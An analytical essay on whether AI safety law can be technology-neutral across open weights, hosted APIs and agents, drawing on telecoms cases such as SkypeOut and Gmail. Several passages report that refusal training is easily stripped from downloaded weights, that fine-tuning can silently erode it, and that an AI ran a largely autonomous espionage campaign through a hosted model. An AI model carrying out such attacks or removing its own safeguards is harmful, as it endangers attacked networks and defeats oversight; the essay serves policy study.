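# Can AI safety regulation stay neutral across open weights, APIs and agents?

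## What does it mean for a rule to be technology-neutral?

A technology-neutral rule sets a result or a duty without naming or favouring a particular technology, so the people who must obey it can choose how to comply. For example, it might limit a car's exhaust emissions rather than require a specific filter. Reed (2007), in *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, traced the phrase in EU legislative documents back to a July 1998 text on protecting minors online, and found it in almost every later EU proposal to regulate information technology. In 2002 the EU made technology neutrality one of the five principles of its telecoms framework.

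Lawmakers now also promise technology-neutral rules for AI safety. This promise is harder to keep for AI because a developer (whoever trains a model) can release the same model in different ways, and who is able to prevent harm depends on how it is released.

Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the models' weights for download. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with the right hardware can run an open-weight model, retrain it or train its safeguards away. The developer cannot monitor or recall the downloaded copies.

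Other developers run the model on their own servers, keep the weights there, and sell access through a hosted API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers over the internet. Because every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can log it, refuse it or close the customer's account.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. For example, an agent can book and pay for a flight, while a chatbot only lists the options. The damage an agent can do depends heavily on whoever sets it up, since that person decides which accounts it can access, how much it can spend and whether anyone approves its steps. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE (the Centre on Regulation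 in Europe), Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that with agents, much of the risk moves from the model to the choices made in deploying it.

The three forms overlap. Open weights and hosted APIs are ways of giving people access to a model, while an agent is a way of using one. An agent can run on a model released either way. A cloud company can also download an open-weight model and rent it out through its own API. The company can then log and refuse requests, but the original developer still can't.

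### The meanings of neutrality

Meyers and colleagues find at least three ideas behind the term "technology-neutral". The first is equal treatment, which means that the law should not discriminate between technologies that do the same job, and should specify the result but let firms and users choose the means. The second is durability. Legislatures cannot reopen a statute every six months, which they call an eternity at the current pace of AI, so drafters should write law that can withstand technical change. The third is non-intervention, often expressed as the slogan that the state should not pick winners. On this view, firms bring their inventions to market and customers decide which survive.

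In practice, they argue, all three lead to much the same advice for drafters. Define things by function. Set outcomes rather than methods. Keep the statute to principles, and let independent regulators fill in details that they can revise faster than a parliament can. (Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell hosted access to AI models, were among the CERRE members that supported the project, though the views are the three authors' own.)

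That is reasonable advice on drafting, but the meanings can conflict once there is a dispute to settle. Kamecke and Körber (2008) describe a German case in *Technological Neutrality in the EC Regulatory Framework for Electronic Communications*. In 2005 Deutsche Telekom, the former state monopoly, began installing a faster kind of broadband line called VDSL in selected cities. Regulation already covered broadband over its older ADSL lines, and people disagreed about whether competitors should get regulated access to the new lines too. Supporters appealed to equal treatment, arguing that the same rules should apply because VDSL mostly delivered services that ADSL could also deliver. Opponents wanted a "regulatory holiday", arguing that nobody builds expensive new networks without the prospect of some temporary monopoly profit. The European Commission agreed with the supporters and made the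 German regulator extend its rules to VDSL.

Kamecke and Körber think the Commission's decision on German broadband did the opposite of what neutrality requires. They argue that competitors who can rent the new lines at a regulated price have less reason to build anything different, so VDSL becomes the standard by default and the state has in effect chosen the technology. The decision satisfied neutrality in the sense of equal treatment but, on their analysis, failed it in the sense of non-intervention.

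Scholars had noticed the ambiguity long before anyone applied the word to AI. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, took the slogan apart, and Craig, in *Technological Neutrality*, a 2013 book chapter on Canadian copyright law, sets out the resulting scheme. Koops sorts uses of the term by whether they stress the purpose of regulation, its consequences or the technique of writing it:

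| Emphasis | What neutrality then requires |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Regulate the effects of an action, not the means; what holds offline should hold online |
| Consequences | Do not discriminate between technologies; do not hamper their development |
| Technique | Write statutes that last; put technology-specific detail in lower-level rules; keep the law readable for those who must follow it |

Technology neutrality can include readability as well as the three meanings CERRE lists. Readability matters because a rule full of technical detail soon becomes one that only specialists can follow.

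Koops defends a modest version of the principle, in which legislation abstracts from particular technologies enough to last, but remains specific enough that people can tell what it requires of them. How abstract a rule should be depends on its goal, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation. AI is highly turbulent, which favours abstract rules, but firms building costly products also want certainty soon, which is a reason to make the rules more concrete.

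Reed is more sceptical. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) begins by complaining that advocates use the term in "divergent senses", and asks whether neutral laws achieve what legislators want from them at all. Reed partly answers this in a companion article of the same year, which finds that the EU had largely succeeded in making its information technology laws neutral, but that those laws still coped badly with change. While Koops is concerned with how abstract a law should be, Reed thinks a law can fail however abstract it is, for a reason discussed below.

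Another sense of technology neutrality, the closest to safety regulation, concerns rules that limit harm to others, such as pollution limits or car safety standards. In *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, Maxwell and Bourreau (2015) equate neutrality in such rules with a performance standard, which fixes the permitted result, as opposed to a design standard, which fixes the equipment. They generally prefer performance standards because design standards age quickly and invite strong firms to lobby for their own technology. They also note that small companies may struggle to work out what would satisfy a performance standard, whereas anyone can understand an order to install a certain component, and that checking results can be expensive for the regulator. Where compliance is hard to verify and the danger is great, as with nuclear power plants, they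 think performance standards may be the wrong tool. How far AI resembles a nuclear plant in this respect depends on how well anyone can measure what a model might do.

### Neutral wording and neutral effect

Kamecke and Körber say that people often misunderstand technology neutrality as a matter of deleting the names of technologies from a rule, which is the easiest way to make it look neutral. Their example comes from the European Commission's list of telecoms markets that probably need regulation. One entry used to refer to "metallic" loops, the copper wires that run to people's homes, until the Commission removed the word in the name of neutrality. They argue that "metallic" identified a bottleneck rather than a preference for copper. The bottleneck was the old network that Deutsche Telekom and its counterparts had inherited from the state monopolies, and it was the reason for regulating.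 Without the word, the entry also covered fibre lines, which have different technical and economic properties, though nobody had first shown that fibre needed the same treatment.

Their central claim is therefore that whether a rule is neutral "cannot be answered without an effects-based economic analysis". The analysis has to examine how the rule affects competition between technologies, which the text alone doesn't show. They accept neutral wording when it comes after the analysis. For instance, a regulator that has established a need for access could require lines of up to 16 megabits per second and let the firm choose between copper and fibre.

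Reed gives another example of a law whose wording is neutral but whose effect is not. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 named no technology, and its definitions covered punched-card readers, personal computers and machines not yet invented. Yet it placed its main duties on a "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. That idea came from the 1970s, when an organisation typically had one computer, one set of files and a handful of technical staff. Reed observes that if the definition is applied strictly to a modern university, almost every academic becomes a controller, with duties to notify the authorities and answer requests from the public. The drafters had built what Reed calls a business model into the law, meaning a picture of who does what with the technology, and business models in computing change almost as fast as the machines.

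This second kind of failure is the one to watch for in AI. Suppose a rule names no technology but requires whoever supplies a model to monitor its use and cut off dangerous users. A company with a hosted API can comply, at some cost, but a developer that has put its weights up for download cannot, because it never sees the users. Whoever drafted the rule had a hosted service in mind, perhaps without noticing. Meyers and colleagues make a similar point about office software, which people can install on their own machines or use in the cloud. The function is the same but the chain of firms behind it is different, so a law written for one chain indirectly favours one technology.

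The rule may still be fair to open weights. A rule is neutral in effect, as the term is used here, if it does not in practice burden one technology more than another that poses the same risk. If a model is more dangerous because nobody can monitor it, the heavier burden may be justified. Kamecke and Körber read the principle as forbidding distinctions that lack proper justification, and they insist that lawmakers must sometimes take technical differences into account to avoid the distortions of "technologically blind regulation". Meyers and colleagues also accept a technology-specific criterion where it is a reasonable proxy for risk.

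*Technological Neutrality* (Craig, 2016) describes a Canadian copyright case about the short previews that online music shops stream to customers. Whether such copying is fair depends partly on how much of it occurs. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to add up all the previews that customers had streamed. That test would formally have been the same for everyone, but the court looked at its effect, which would have been to put digital services at a disadvantage.

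Kamecke and Körber's argument applies only partly to AI safety. They write about access to networks, where the aim is competition and the market can plausibly determine which technology should win, and they conclude that less regulation best serves neutrality. Safety rules exist because some of the harm falls on people outside the sale, and customers' choices reflect little of that harm. Regulators can still use the same method, comparing the burden a rule places on each form of AI with the risk that form poses. This is difficult to do in advance. Kamecke and Körber themselves criticize the Commission for pronouncing on VDSL's success before the services had reached the market.

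### Objections in principle

Some critics doubt that better drafting or better economics can make technology neutrality workable. Much of their case comes from American copyright law, which has relied on neutral language for decades. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), calls the principle "suboptimal and often self-defeating". Linford, in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (2016), replies to Greenberg point by point but concedes that the diagnosis is mostly right.

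The most obvious complaint about technology-neutral laws is that they are vague, because a law that avoids naming technologies has to use general terms. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's famous example was a rule against vehicles in the park, which leaves unclear whether ambulances or pushchairs are banned. In Greenberg's view, a neutral law becomes vaguer with age, because new inventions keep raising unclear cases while legislators, believing the law to be future-proof, leave it alone. A rule against skateboards would be clearer, but Linford argues that it would not stay clear for long, since courts would have to decide whether a Segway or a hoverboard counts as a skateboard. A statute that lists technologies replaces one unclear boundary with many, because a court must compare each invention with every item on the list.

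The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 doesn't settle the debate over technology-neutral rules. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) reports that the Act was meant to accommodate new technology, but parts of it are now decades out of date. This seems to weaken the claim that neutral rules last longer. Yet Cooper's *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (2026) examines gaps in the same statute and concludes that the field needs technology-neutral rules. A more practical response to the vagueness of neutral rules is to combine abstract rules with concrete ones, which Koops recommends along with periodic review. Maxwell and Bourreau note that some neutral rules give examples of technologies that will satisfy them while still allowing others.

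When a legislature writes in general terms, regulators and courts have to decide what the law means, and critics say this quietly transfers power to them. Maxwell and Bourreau warn that flexible rules tempt regulators to intervene in new markets before there is any evidence of a lasting problem. Courts gain power too. In 2014 the US Supreme Court considered whether Aereo, a company that relayed broadcast television using a separate tiny antenna for each subscriber, infringed copyright. The majority ruled against Aereo because its service was, to the customer, just like cable television. The dissenters, applying the same statute, would have ruled the other way because subscribers set each one-to-one transmission in motion. Judges could split in a similar way over whether to treat a downloaded AI model like a hosted one, depending on whether they look at what the model produces or at who runs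 the machine.

Defenders answer that under any system, somebody must apply old words to new things. Linford points out that courts reason by analogy in nearly every case. Greenberg's own remedy, a mix of neutrality and specificity called "technological discrimination", also leaves courts and agencies to decide whether the law covers an innovation. Meyers and colleagues go further and treat delegation as a strength, because regulators have expertise and can adapt their instruments quickly, provided that firms deal openly with them and don't exploit their own greater knowledge. That is a demanding condition in a field where a few companies understand their own systems far better than any public body does.

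The deepest objection is that neutrality hides political choices. Every neutral rule takes the treatment of some older technology as its baseline, and the choice of baseline helps some people and hurts others. Greenberg argues that extending existing copyright to each new medium protects established firms against newcomers, however the law is worded. Craig calls neutrality a myth that people too often invoke to obscure inequality, self-interest or a political agenda. Craig cites a 2002 paper on traffic data, the records of who contacted whom, in which Hosein and Escudero Pascual feared that neutral drafting could "reduce democratic protections and oversight". For example, a power to collect telephone records reveals far more about a person once it also covers the internet.

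Hildebrandt and Tielemans draw a different lesson in *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law* (2013). They argue that technology is never neutral, so a law that ignores it may let a particular design erode a right that the law exists to protect. When that happens, legislators need a technology-specific rule to compensate. A neutral legal order therefore sometimes requires specific rules. This is close to the distinction between a rule's wording and its effect, except that the effect is judged by human rights rather than competition.

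Linford accepts that neutrality involves value choices but denies that this makes it a pretence, because Congress openly chose to extend copyright to new technologies and the rule applies equally to all of them. Requiring copyright owners to petition for protection each time a new technology appeared would be just as political and would favour the newcomers. Craig talks of neutrality as a myth but also keeps the principle, as a goal that no law attains, and would have courts ask whether a rule still serves its purpose when the technology changes. Both replies work only if the purpose and the baseline are explicit. For AI, a lawmaker therefore has to say whether two models count as alike because they can do the same things, pose the same danger, or reach the public in the same way.

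## Which safety duties can open weights, APIs and agents each fulfil?

Whether a rule is neutral in effect depends partly on who can obey it. AI safety laws and company policies draw on a fairly small set of duties, and eight are common enough to compare: pre-release testing (checking a model for dangerous abilities before others get access to it), user screening, monitoring, logging, patching, withdrawal, incident reporting and protecting the weights from theft.

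The table shows who can perform each duty. "Host" means the company whose servers run the model, usually the developer but sometimes a cloud company renting out an open-weight model. "Deployer" means whoever uses an AI system in their own work or service, so an agent's deployer is the person or firm that sets it up.

| Duty | Downloaded model | Hosted model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Developer, before publication only, and without knowing how others will alter the model | Developer, before launch and again after each change | Developer tests the model; deployer tests it with its actual tools and permissions |
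| User screening | Nobody, once copies circulate | Host, when a customer opens an account | Deployer decides who may instruct the agent |
| Monitoring | Only whoever runs the copy | Host, for every request | Deployer sees the actions; a host sees only what passes through the model |
| Logging | Only whoever runs the copy, if they choose to | Host | Deployer, and any outside service the agent uses |
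| Patching | Developer can publish a fixed version but cannot make anyone install it | Host, for all customers at once | Deployer fixes tools and permissions; whoever controls the model fixes the model |
| Withdrawal | Nobody can withdraw every copy | Host | Deployer can switch off its own agent; a host can cut off agents that use its API |
| Incident reporting | Whoever runs the copy; the developer knows only what others tell it | Host, from its own records | Deployer |
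| Protecting weights | Developer, until publication | Host | Whoever holds the weights; deployer guards the agent's passwords and accounts |

Access explains most of these differences. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) says that the developer of a closed model (one whose weights stay private) can keep improving the model's safeguards as people find weaknesses in them. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses this ability, along with its other controls over the model.

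Testing transfers best, since an open-weight developer can run the same tests as anyone else. It has only one chance to act on the results, though. Some developers soften this by hosting the model first. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese lab offered that model through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. For those twelve days Moonshot had every power in the "hosted" column. Outsiders can use such a window too. British and American government testers published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot was due to release the weights of that earlier model. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

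Patches work for ordinary downloadable software largely because most users want the fix. They work less well for open weights when the flaw is that the model will help with a crime, because the people the patch is meant to stop have good reason to keep the old version.

Protecting weights matters most to a host, because its other powers depend on the weights staying secure. A thief who copies them can use the model as if it had been downloaded, and the host cannot monitor or withdraw that copy. Open-weight developers may also have weights to protect, such as those of a more dangerous version they decided not to publish.

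Agents spread the duties over more people. If an agent runs on a hosted API, both the host and the deployer can stop it, but they see different parts of what it does. For example, the host sees a request to write some code, while the deployer can see that the code later deleted a customer database. If the agent runs on downloaded weights, the deployer may be the only one who can see what it does.

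### A 24-hour clause

Suppose a statute reads, "The developer must be able to stop a dangerous use within 24 hours." It requires a result without specifying a technology or method, as most of the drafting advice above recommends. (California's legislature once passed a shutdown duty, but the governor vetoed it.) Now suppose a criminal group is using a model to break into hospital networks, and the police tell the developer on Monday morning.

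A developer that hosts the model can comply. Its staff can search the logs, close the group's accounts and block similar requests. If that fails, they can switch the model off for everyone. The group may still return under another name, and a small company would need somebody on call at weekends.

If the developer has published the weights, it can delete the download page, ask other sites to remove their copies and declare that the group has broken the licence. None of this stops the group's copy from running on a machine the developer cannot see. Licence terms are also weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it. If the group had rented the model from a cloud company, that company could cut off the group's access, but the clause puts the duty on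 the developer.

The open-weight developer has been in breach since the day it published the weights, not just since Monday, because after publishing it could no longer stop anyone from using them. The clause therefore effectively bans publishing the weights of any model that has a dangerous use, however modest. A legislature might want that ban for some models, but a member voting for a 24-hour limit could easily not realise they were also voting for the ban.

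With an agent, the deployer can end the program, cancel its passwords and freeze its payment card, probably within minutes. This doesn't stop another deployer from running the same model with the same tools. It also doesn't bring back the emails the agent has sent or the money it has moved, so 24 hours is a very long time for a system that acts every few seconds. And because the clause names the developer, it may not cover the deployer at all.

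The clause is unfair to open weights when the model is weak, because it forbids their release but only inconveniences the other form of release, with little difference in danger between the two. The heavier burden may be justified for a model that could shut down a hospital. Rewriting the clause to bind "whoever runs the model" would give everyone a duty they could physically perform, but in the hospital case that duty would fall on the criminals.

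### How well do safeguards survive release?

The missing powers would matter less if developers could build lasting safeguards into the weights. The usual method is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI reports that people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. Filters that screen each request can be stronger, but they are separate from the model, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out.

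Safeguards can also fail without anyone attacking them. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it further) on their own data, and standard evaluations often did not detect the change. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to its own records could end up with a less safe model without knowing it. This is a reason to put some testing duties on downstream modifiers (people who alter a model that another party released) as well as on the original developer.

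In several tests in 2026, open-weight models rarely refused potentially harmful tasks, even before anyone had altered them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The news site The Decoder reported a similar result for Kimi K3 on offensive hacking in the British and American assessment.

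These tests are weaker evidence about the durability of safeguards than they may seem, because a model that refuses almost nothing at release has little for users to remove. The results better reflect how much effort the developers made. They may have seen little point in safeguards that others could remove, or perhaps nobody required any. A cloud company could still add its own filter to the same model, so the lack of refusals depends partly on how someone runs it.

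### Does removing dangerous material from training help?

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Simple tricks can't extract knowledge that a model never acquired, although a determined user can try to teach it to the model. This is one of the few precautions that an open-weight developer can take as thoroughly as a developer that hosts its model.

Moonshot tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot then compared versions on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

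| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor, K3, and the model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

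One likely reason is that exploiting software takes much the same skill as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot was working hard to improve that skill. Another is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of further training, so it probably kept K3's knowledge of hacking. A developer that filtered its data from the start might do better. Filtering might also work better for subjects that depend more on specific facts and less on general skill, but Moonshot's test covers only hacking.

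AISI later ran its own tests on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model performed about as well on three new ranges as a closed model Anthropic had launched in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest range.

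The DeepSeek score also suggests that one developer's restraint protects the public much less when a competitor does not share it. Anyone who wanted a downloadable hacking assistant could choose DeepSeek's model, which did better on Moonshot's own test. This is an argument for a common rule over voluntary care.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

How much a host's extra powers improve safety depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. If the gap were ten years, monitoring closed models would protect people from the most dangerous abilities for a decade, but if it were a week, what hosts did would hardly matter.

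In practice, open-weight models trail closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released, and the other 29 days are the time since then. Several earlier open-weight flagships were roughly two to six months behind at launch. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the most advanced AI may be longer.

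The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and found that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, a difference in score similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not.

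For hacking, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tests of particular skills. The seven-month figure comes from AISI's cyber ranges, including a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has few of them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, gives a similar figure based on GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai.

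AISI treats the gap as a few months in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before comparable abilities become available without the same safeguards. Downloadable models can also be cheaper to run. One long attempt on a range cost about $85 with the closed models in the comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model made less progress.

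At any given time, the best open-weight model is less capable than the best closed one, which offsets some of the danger from its missing controls. A rule that assumed open weights were always riskier would be wrong about many pairs of models. But a less capable model can still cause harm. In its December results, AISI found that the gap had broadly held while openly available models had become better at hacking. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A regulator worried about a particular harm therefore needs to ask whether a model can cause it, regardless of how the model ranks against others.

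### Hosting is no guarantee, and openness has safety benefits

The table shows what hosts can do, but they don't always succeed. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, says that in autumn 2025 Anthropic disclosed the first large espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself. The attackers used Anthropic's hosted model, and account controls and monitoring did not keep them out. Those measures did allow Anthropic to discover the campaign, close accounts and tell the public. If the attackers had used a downloaded model, its developer might never have known.

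Hosts can also lose control of their models' abilities through distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. The copier doesn't need the weights, because it can send many requests and save the replies. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was so far behind the leading American models at building software exploits. This is far from proof that Moonshot copied anyone. But if distillation does pass on abilities, a host that wants to contain them has to monitor for copying as well as criminal use, in addition to protecting the weights.

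Open weights also help outsiders check models. AISI says some safety research requires access to the weights, including some by its own team that studies how models work internally. Outsiders can test a hosted model's answers through its API, as both governments do, but they depend on the host for anything deeper. The host can also change the model between tests, whereas a downloaded model stays the same, so other researchers can repeat an experiment exactly.

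How much outsiders can check depends on which parts of a model are open. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, argue that lawmakers should stop sorting models into "open" and "closed", because a developer can publish the weights but keep the training data secret, or document a model well but restrict its use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues in favour of openness, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. An outsider could not confirm from the weights alone that Moonshot had removed all its hacking material, for example, and would need to see the training data.

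Some uses are beyond the reach of a hosted model. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone, with no signal. A duty to monitor every use would end that service, because its value lies in working without a connection. The duty sounds neutral, but it would burden a leaf-disease detector that poses no risk to anyone.

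### Is safety a property of the model?

The cassava example fits an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, summarised in Slater's *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026), that safety depends on deployment and the surrounding systems as well as the model. An IT department and a fraudster could make identical requests for a friendly email asking staff to confirm their account details. The model alone provides no way to distinguish them, and the people best placed to stop the fraud may be those who run the company's email filter. Booz Allen takes a similar view from the attacker's side, arguing that testing a model in isolation understates the risk, which comes from the model together with its tools, the software around it and its freedom to act.

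If they are right, a rule that puts every duty on the developer is poorly targeted, however the developer releases the model. Slater concludes that duties should depend on what an actor actually knows and controls, and cites a 2025 California law that required operating system providers to ask users their age at account setup. Apple and Microsoft can do this easily, but volunteers maintain some versions of the free operating system Linux, and these versions may have no central accounts. After the volunteers and others objected, legislators exempted anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it.

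The age-check solution is a limited model for regulating dangerous AI. Exempting Linux left most of the law working, because companies with account systems still had to ask users' ages. Exempting open-weight developers from a duty to stop attacks could leave nobody to perform it. Matching duties to control works when someone is able and willing to carry out each important duty, but the table lists no such person for withdrawing a downloaded model.

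Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also strongest for harms that depend on context, such as fraud, and weaker for abilities that are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. A model that can plan and carry out a long network attack has that ability in every deployment. When the deployer is the attacker, the attacker chooses the tools that make up the "surrounding system", and only the victim's safeguards remain. Those can be good, and AISI notes that its ranges lacked the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected network, but a small hospital may lack them too.

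A model's properties do not determine how developers should release it to the public. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the same weights on 3 November, when only Moonshot could run it, as on the next day, when anyone could, so it would have scored the same on a hacking test on both dates. But the number of people who could stop misuse changed overnight, and a rule based only on test scores would treat the two days alike.

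## What happened when telecoms law tried to be neutral?

Before 2002, according to Maxwell and Bourreau, European law had separate rules for telephone, cable and mobile networks, even though digital technology was making it possible to deliver the same service over any of them. The EU replaced these rules with a common framework centred on *Directive 2002/21/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), usually called the Framework Directive. It required national regulators to take "the utmost account of the desirability of making regulations technologically neutral", though they could still promote a particular service, such as digital television, when they had a good reason.

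The scope of the new rules depended largely on how they defined a network and a service. The network definition lasted well, but the service definition led to years of litigation over internet calls and email.

### A definition that lasted and one that didn't

The Framework Directive defined an electronic communications network roughly as any system that carries signals by wire, radio, light or other electromagnetic means, whatever information the signals contain. It listed examples, including satellites, cable television and even power lines, to show that nothing was excluded. Meyers and colleagues consider this a success because the definition also covered many technologies that arrived after 2002.

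The EU kept almost the same words when it rewrote its telecoms law in 2018. The main addition was that a network counts "whether or not based on a permanent infrastructure or centralised administration capacity". The drafters were thinking of networks with no central operator, such as connected cars that link to each other by radio. The old wording did not mention an operator, but they evidently wanted to remove any doubt that these networks were covered.

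The definition of an electronic communications service looked just as neutral. It covered any service, normally paid for, that "consists wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" on such networks. It excluded services that provide content, such as supplying films over a phone line. An accompanying recital (an explanatory note at the start of an EU law) said that voice telephony and services conveying email were covered.

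This definition worked well as long as the company that sold a phone call also carried it, which was still usual in 2002. The EU acknowledged in its 2018 rewrite that the older directives reflected a history in which telecoms companies were "vertically integrated", meaning that they both ran networks and sold services over them. But software companies were starting to offer calls and messages over internet connections that customers bought from somebody else. Even if a caller noticed no difference, it was no longer obvious whether the company providing the call was conveying any signals.

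A company that provided an electronic communications service had to register with the national regulator. In Belgium, it also had duties concerning security, data protection and access to emergency services, according to the law firm Eubelius' *SkypeOut is subject to the Electronic Communications Act* (2019). A competitor outside the definition could offer much the same service without these obligations.

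### SkypeOut: responsible for signals that others carry

Skype was a program for making calls over the internet. Calls between Skype users were free. SkypeOut, a paid feature that let users call landlines and mobiles from a computer, became the subject of a court case.

In May 2011 the Belgian regulator, IBPT, asked Skype to register. Skype refused, saying it did not transmit signals itself. The customer's internet provider carried each call as far as a gateway to the telephone network, and telephone companies carried it from there. After five years of letters and hearings, IBPT fined Skype €223,454. Skype appealed, and the Belgian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the definition meant.

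In *Skype v IBPT* (2019), the CJEU held that SkypeOut fell within the definition of an electronic communications service. Applying a test from an earlier case, the court considered whether Skype was responsible to its customers for getting the signal through, regardless of who owned the wires. Skype charged its users for calls and paid telephone companies to complete them. Those companies had no contract with Skype's users, so Skype was responsible to the users if a call failed to go through.

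Skype's terms and conditions disclaimed responsibility for carrying signals, but the court held that this made no difference. If a disclaimer were enough, any company could avoid the law by adding one to its terms. It also didn't matter that SkypeOut was an optional feature of a larger program.

The judgment covers only SkypeOut, a paid service that connects to telephone numbers through agreements with telephone companies. Free calls between Skype users were not at issue. The court remarked in passing that some other features, such as screen sharing and instant text messages, were not electronic communications services. Meyers and colleagues cite that passage when they say that internet calling services such as Skype fell outside the definition, but SkypeOut fell inside it.

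### Gmail: conveying signals, but not mainly

Eight days later, the same five judges decided a similar dispute about Gmail. In 2012, the German regulator had ordered Google to register the service, and a court in Cologne had agreed with the regulator. The Cologne court reasoned that Google used the internet providers' work for its own purposes and that people used Gmail mainly to communicate with others.

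Google's servers look up where an email should go, break it into packets and send these onto the internet. The packets travel through networks that other companies run, by a route that can change constantly and that the sender can't control. Google argued that the internet providers, rather than Google, conveyed the signals. The regulator replied that email is impossible without conveying signals, and that this should be enough for telecoms law to cover Google's email service.

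In *Google LLC v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2019), the CJEU accepted that Google conveyed some signals but held that Gmail did not consist "wholly or mainly" in conveying them. Internet providers and network operators did most of that work and were responsible for it. Google also ran some networks in Germany and might have to register those, but this did not make Gmail a telecommunications service. The CJEU left it to the German court to check whether anything else made Google responsible to its users for the signals. That court ruled for Google in February 2020, according to the law firm Heuking's *Email services are not telecommunications services* (2020).

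Both rulings follow from the wording, but they are hard to explain to anyone who uses the services. Skype and Google each relied on other companies' networks to let people communicate. Skype was covered because of how it arranged its contracts and payments. Gmail was not, although according to the recital the directive covered services conveying email. The drafters were presumably thinking of an internet provider that gave its subscribers an email account with their connection.

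The law firm Bird & Bird wrote in *The Gmail judgment of the Court of Justice* that the status of messaging apps under the old definition was still undecided, although regulators would now find it hard to argue that the definition covered them.

### How the 2018 Code moved the line

The EU had already decided to replace the definition by the time of these rulings. *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), known as the European Electronic Communications Code, was adopted in December 2018, but member states had until the end of 2020 to apply it, so the court was still interpreting the old definition.

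The Code starts from what a service does for its users. Its recitals say that people increasingly replace phone calls and text messages with online services that do the same job, and that users don't care whether a provider "conveys signals itself". The new definition still includes services that mainly carry signals, but adds internet access and "interpersonal communications services", which let a limited number of people, chosen by the sender, exchange information and reply to each other. Email, messaging apps and group chats count, but blogs, websites and social networks do not. A chat function in an online game may also be excluded if it is only a minor part of the game.

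The Code also allows a free service to count as one "normally provided for remuneration", a point the court had not needed to decide about Gmail. According to its recitals, remuneration can take the form of users' personal data or their exposure to advertisements.

Having brought these services in, the Code divides them according to whether they connect with public telephone numbers:

| Service | Under the 2002 definition | Under the 2018 Code |
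|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phone call | Inside | Inside, number-based |
| SkypeOut call to a phone | Inside | Inside, number-based |
| Free call between two Skype users | Not at issue in the SkypeOut case | Inside, number-independent |
| Text message within Skype | Outside, according to a passing remark by the court | Inside, number-independent |
| Gmail | Outside | Inside, number-independent |

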